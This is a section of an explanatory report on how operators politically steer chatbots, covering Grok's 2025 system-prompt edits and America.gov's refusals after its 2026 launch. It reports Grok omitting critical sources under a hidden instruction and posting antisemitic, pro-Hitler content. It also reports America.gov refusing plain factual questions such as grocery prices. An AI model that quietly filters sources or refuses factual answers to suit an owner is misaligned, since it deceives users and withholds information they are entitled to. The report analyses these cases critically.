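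## Two other cases of political control: Grok and America.gov

Commentators concluded from Truth Search AI's contradictions of Trump that the recorded past limits what an owner can make a chatbot say. Two other cases are harder tests of that idea. In 2025, instructions written at Elon Musk's AI company changed how its chatbot Grok answered. In September 2026, the federal government's chatbot, America.gov, began refusing political questions within hours of its launch.

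### The argument from the archive

David Karpf told Harwell, "Their own AI is now being too 'woke' for them." Karpf's point about archived statements concerned only what people in power cannot erase. Harwell added that companies that tried to make chatbots favor an ideology had "faced their own disasters".

The New Republic used these two points to conclude that an owner must choose between accuracy and conspicuous failure. A language model needs an enormous dataset to be useful, and nobody can trim a dataset of that size to fit Trump's claims. If an owner forces a partisan view on the model anyway, the magazine argued, the chatbot becomes both inaccurate and extremist.

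The argument is strongest for events that left many connected records. Court rulings, official counts and thousands of news reports on the 2020 election agree that Joe Biden won. A chatbot that said Trump won would also have to explain why Biden took office in 2021 and why so many judges ruled as they did. Its owner would have to override the record on each of these points, however users worded their questions.

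An owner who could change political answers quietly and precisely would escape the dilemma. So would an owner whose chatbot declined to answer, because the argument applies only to what a chatbot can assert.

### Grok

Grok is the chatbot of Musk's AI company, then called xAI, and it replies publicly to users on X. The company had already tried something close to quiet and precise steering in February 2025, when someone at xAI added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that the line temporarily kept such sources out of Grok's answers.

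xAI left Grok's system prompt open for anyone to read, and several X users found the line and posted about it. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that the company had then reversed the change. He blamed an employee who had not asked anyone for confirmation, and added that this person had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

This small episode fits the dilemma poorly. The instruction changed the answers in the intended direction, and Fortune's account mentions no wider damage to the chatbot. The instruction failed because people could read it, and it might have lasted much longer on a chatbot with a secret system prompt.

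The better-known failure came in July 2025, after Musk had pushed xAI to make Grok more "politically incorrect". On 8 July, Grok began writing antisemitic posts on X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed posts and apologized four days later. According to Harwell, the company blamed a code update that told Grok, among other things, not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media" or be too "afraid to offend". xAI said the update had inadvertently left Grok vulnerable to parroting "extremist views".

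The explanation describes a plausible mechanism. When Grok replies on X, the posts it answers become part of its input, much as retrieved web pages do in an answer engine. Instructions to distrust mainstream sources and risk giving offense would make the model less likely than usual to reject extreme material in those posts. The word "inadvertently" deserves more caution because it comes from the company responsible. xAI may well not have foreseen the Nazi posts, but it wrote the instructions, which matched what Musk had publicly asked for.

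The July case counts against a strong version of the archive argument. Historians, courts and survivors have documented Hitler's crimes at least as thoroughly as anyone has documented the 2020 election, yet a few sentences of instruction were enough to make Grok praise him. The case supports the other half of the dilemma, since the change produced a conspicuous failure. But xAI had told Grok to adopt a general attitude, not to repeat a particular falsehood, so the episode does not show what would happen to a chatbot with narrower instructions.

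Grok's everyday political answers are more informative on that point than its worst posts. In September 2025, The New York Times published a comparison of how successive versions of Grok answered a set of political survey questions. By 11 July, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while the answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. xAI's changes could therefore shift ordinary answers without turning them into propaganda, but the answers did not all move in the same direction.

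Surveys like this measure attitudes. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* describes a similar approach, in which researchers gave chatbots the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test and a 16-question Pew Research Center quiz. The researchers called such tests an "imperfect proxy" for political leaning. A chatbot could move to the right on taxes and still name the correct winner of every election. The Times's result therefore shows that instructions and other updates can change a chatbot's opinions, but Karpf was talking about facts.

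xAI has published little that would help outsiders follow Grok's politics since then. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) noted that the company's model card for Grok 4, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, acknowledged political bias but gave no meaningful detail on reducing it. The card for the next version, Grok 4.1, did not contain the word "bias".

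### America.gov

Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 as a single entrance to federal services and called its chatbot "damn good". The White House's National Design Studio built the site, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, runs it. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reported that the chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and Grok and draws its answers from about 29,000 government websites.

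Like Truth Search AI, America.gov uses restricted sources, but it discloses the restriction on its homepage. Its answers also contradicted Trump, even though they relied on official sources. According to the Associated Press, the chatbot said official sources "do not show that widespread fraud changed the 2020 presidential election outcome". Asked about a third term, it cited the 22nd Amendment, which bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. It also attributed recent global warming largely to human emissions, according to ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), a reprint of the AP story.

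Refusals began the same day. Reports of what happened next seem to conflict, partly because each outlet tested the site at different times. In order, with times in US Eastern time, they run as follows:

- Tuesday 29 September, morning. The chatbot answered political questions. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, asked about Trump's claim that grocery prices had "come way down" and learned that they "have not fallen sharply since January 2025".
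- Tuesday, during Trump's launch speech. When the Associated Press asked about the 2020 election again, the chatbot replied that it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave the same response on whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies.
- Tuesday afternoon. The chatbot refused Legum's question about grocery prices.
- Tuesday evening. Legum found that it was answering such questions again, including one about childhood vaccines.
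- Wednesday 30 September, about 9:15 am. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, got refusals on the election, January 6 and Barack Obama's birthplace. A colleague in Arkansas got the answer that Biden had won.
- Wednesday morning. CNN's fact-checker, Daniel Dale, found that the chatbot no longer answered questions about the election, inflation and "numerous other topics", according to Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026).
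- Wednesday, time not given. The news agency AFP got a refusal on the election but a plain "No" on whether inflation under Biden was the worst ever, as The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reported.
- Wednesday, about 4:45 pm. Lotz was again getting answers on all three of the morning's questions.

America.gov therefore resumed answering at least twice, but not for everyone at once. The headlines that it had stopped contradicting Trump were accurate for some users at some hours. Dale and AFP reported opposite results on inflation for the same Wednesday, and both could be right if they asked at different times or got different responses by chance.

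David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel agency, gave Lotz several innocent explanations for the inconsistent answers. If a question is borderline "too political" for the model, chance may determine whether it answers or refuses. Gemini and Grok may handle the same question differently. The site also stores some answers for up to two hours, so one user may get an answer written earlier for another. Wording also affected the responses in Florida, where asking who won in 2020 brought a different response from asking what federal sources say about it.

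These explanations fit Wednesday's mixture better than Tuesday's change. If chance or a difference between the two models were the whole cause, some refusals should have appeared in the first hours, when reporters were asking many political questions, but none of the reports describes any. Refusals then began on several subjects during the launch event, and Legum met another that afternoon. Storing answers can prolong a refusal but cannot start one. Most likely, someone changed the chatbot's instructions or filters on Tuesday and then adjusted them, though neither the White House nor the GSA has confirmed this.

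The motive is harder to judge. A site for passports and Medicare has a legitimate reason to avoid political commentary, and its operators may have wanted to stop reporters from using it as a fact-checking service. But that reason doesn't apply well to grocery prices, because the chatbot had answered Legum with figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the kind of federal information it is supposed to supply.

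The White House did not settle the matter. It told Lotz only that updates to the site would continue, so that Americans got "the most accurate and reliable federal information". An official gave Dale a similar statement on the first day and added that "the President and Administration have been clear about issues surrounding the 2020 election", according to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026). That remark suggests that the administration had noticed and disliked the answer on the election, but the official did not admit to any change.

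On 2 October, 24matins' *Le chatbot du gouvernement Trump a déjà cessé de parler politique* (2026) reported that the chatbot had stopped discussing politics, but it was describing the change in the first twenty-four hours. Nobody appears to have published a later test, so it is unclear whether America.gov names the winner of the 2020 election as of December 2026. The next version, planned for early 2027, will let people complete applications and renewals through the site.

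### The executive order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, two weeks before Truth Search AI launched and well before America.gov opened, Trump signed an executive order that gave the administration a written standard for political bias in chatbots. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) starts from the premise that ideological biases built into models can distort their output, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion policies as a leading example.

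The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking means prioritizing historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) summarizes the neutrality principle as barring developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers. Agencies can make exceptions for national security systems.

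The order covers only what the government buys, so it doesn't apply to Truth Social, a private platform. Under the order, the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private ...", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Trump Media could legally run a chatbot as partisan as it liked. Critics thought the order might still influence private products, since companies that want federal contracts have to satisfy it. The Brennan Center (2025) predicted that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable.

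Enforcement has been light so far. The Office of Management and Budget, which supervises federal agencies for the White House, issued the detailed rules in December 2025. They require models to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". Hickok found that vendors may evaluate their own models and that user complaints go mainly to the vendor. Most large developers already had contracts, and Hickok found that agencies need to amend existing ones only "to the extent practicable".

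Grok is an example of this. In September 2025, two months after the Hitler posts, xAI signed an 18-month contract to supply Grok to the government for $0.42 per agency. A coalition of civil society groups later warned that Grok violated the order, citing its claims of "white genocide" in South Africa and statements that appeared to cast doubt on the Holocaust's death toll. Hickok's organization belonged to the coalition, so her account comes from a critic, but the administration's choices are on the record. A White House official told senators that the consequences of selling the government an inaccurate model were "pretty harsh". As of March 2026 the administration had not imposed any on xAI, and six months later it used Grok to power America.gov.

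America.gov also exposes a gap in the order, since an agency could satisfy every rule for vendors while blocking accurate answers itself. The order's principles are aimed at developers and the models they sell, but the refusals may have come from instructions written by government staff. A refusal to name the winner of an election is hard to call untruthful because it contains no false statement, but it does not prioritize historical accuracy either.

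### Three methods compared

| Case | What the operator changed | Effect on answers | Side effects | What users could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Search AI, from August 2025 | Sources, apparently through an allowlist | Different links, but still contradictions of Trump | Few outlets on any subject, even films | The links, but not the restriction |
| Grok, February 2025 | Instructions to ignore certain critical sources | Grok left those sources out | None reported beyond the embarrassment | The instruction itself |
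| Grok, July 2025 | Instructions to defer less to the media and worry less about offending | A hostile, extremist tone | Antisemitic and pro-Hitler posts | The posts, and later xAI's explanation |
| America.gov, September 2026 | Probably instructions or filters that trigger refusals, on top of official sources | No answer on some political subjects, at some hours | Refusals on prices and other official data | The refusals, but not the rule behind them |

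The comparison is rough because the operators used different models and had different aims, and Trump Media may not have wanted to change any answers at all. Still, restricting the sources had the least effect on the substance of answers, both at Truth Social and in America.gov's first hours. Instructions had the most effect, and the most precise one, Grok's February line, had the fewest unintended effects. When active, refusals reliably blocked the unwelcome answer, but they also blocked answers that had little to do with partisan politics.

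Some of these methods are easier for users to notice than others. A refusal is obvious to the person who asked, and America.gov's drew national coverage within a day. An excluded source is noticeable only if someone compares the links with those of another tool, as Axios did with Truth Search AI. A hidden instruction may be even harder to detect, because the answer can look complete and include ordinary links. When Axios asked America.gov about its rules, the chatbot replied, "I cannot share or reconstruct internal instructions."

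The government writes the pages that America.gov's chatbot searches, so an administration can also revise or delete them, whereas Trump Media cannot edit Fox News's old reports. Hickok recalls that soon after Trump returned to office, the government removed its published information on federal uses of AI from AI.gov. If officials did the same with reports on the 2020 election, copies would survive in newspapers and private archives, consistent with Karpf's argument. A chatbot restricted to federal websites would not search those copies, so it would have the record only from its models' training.
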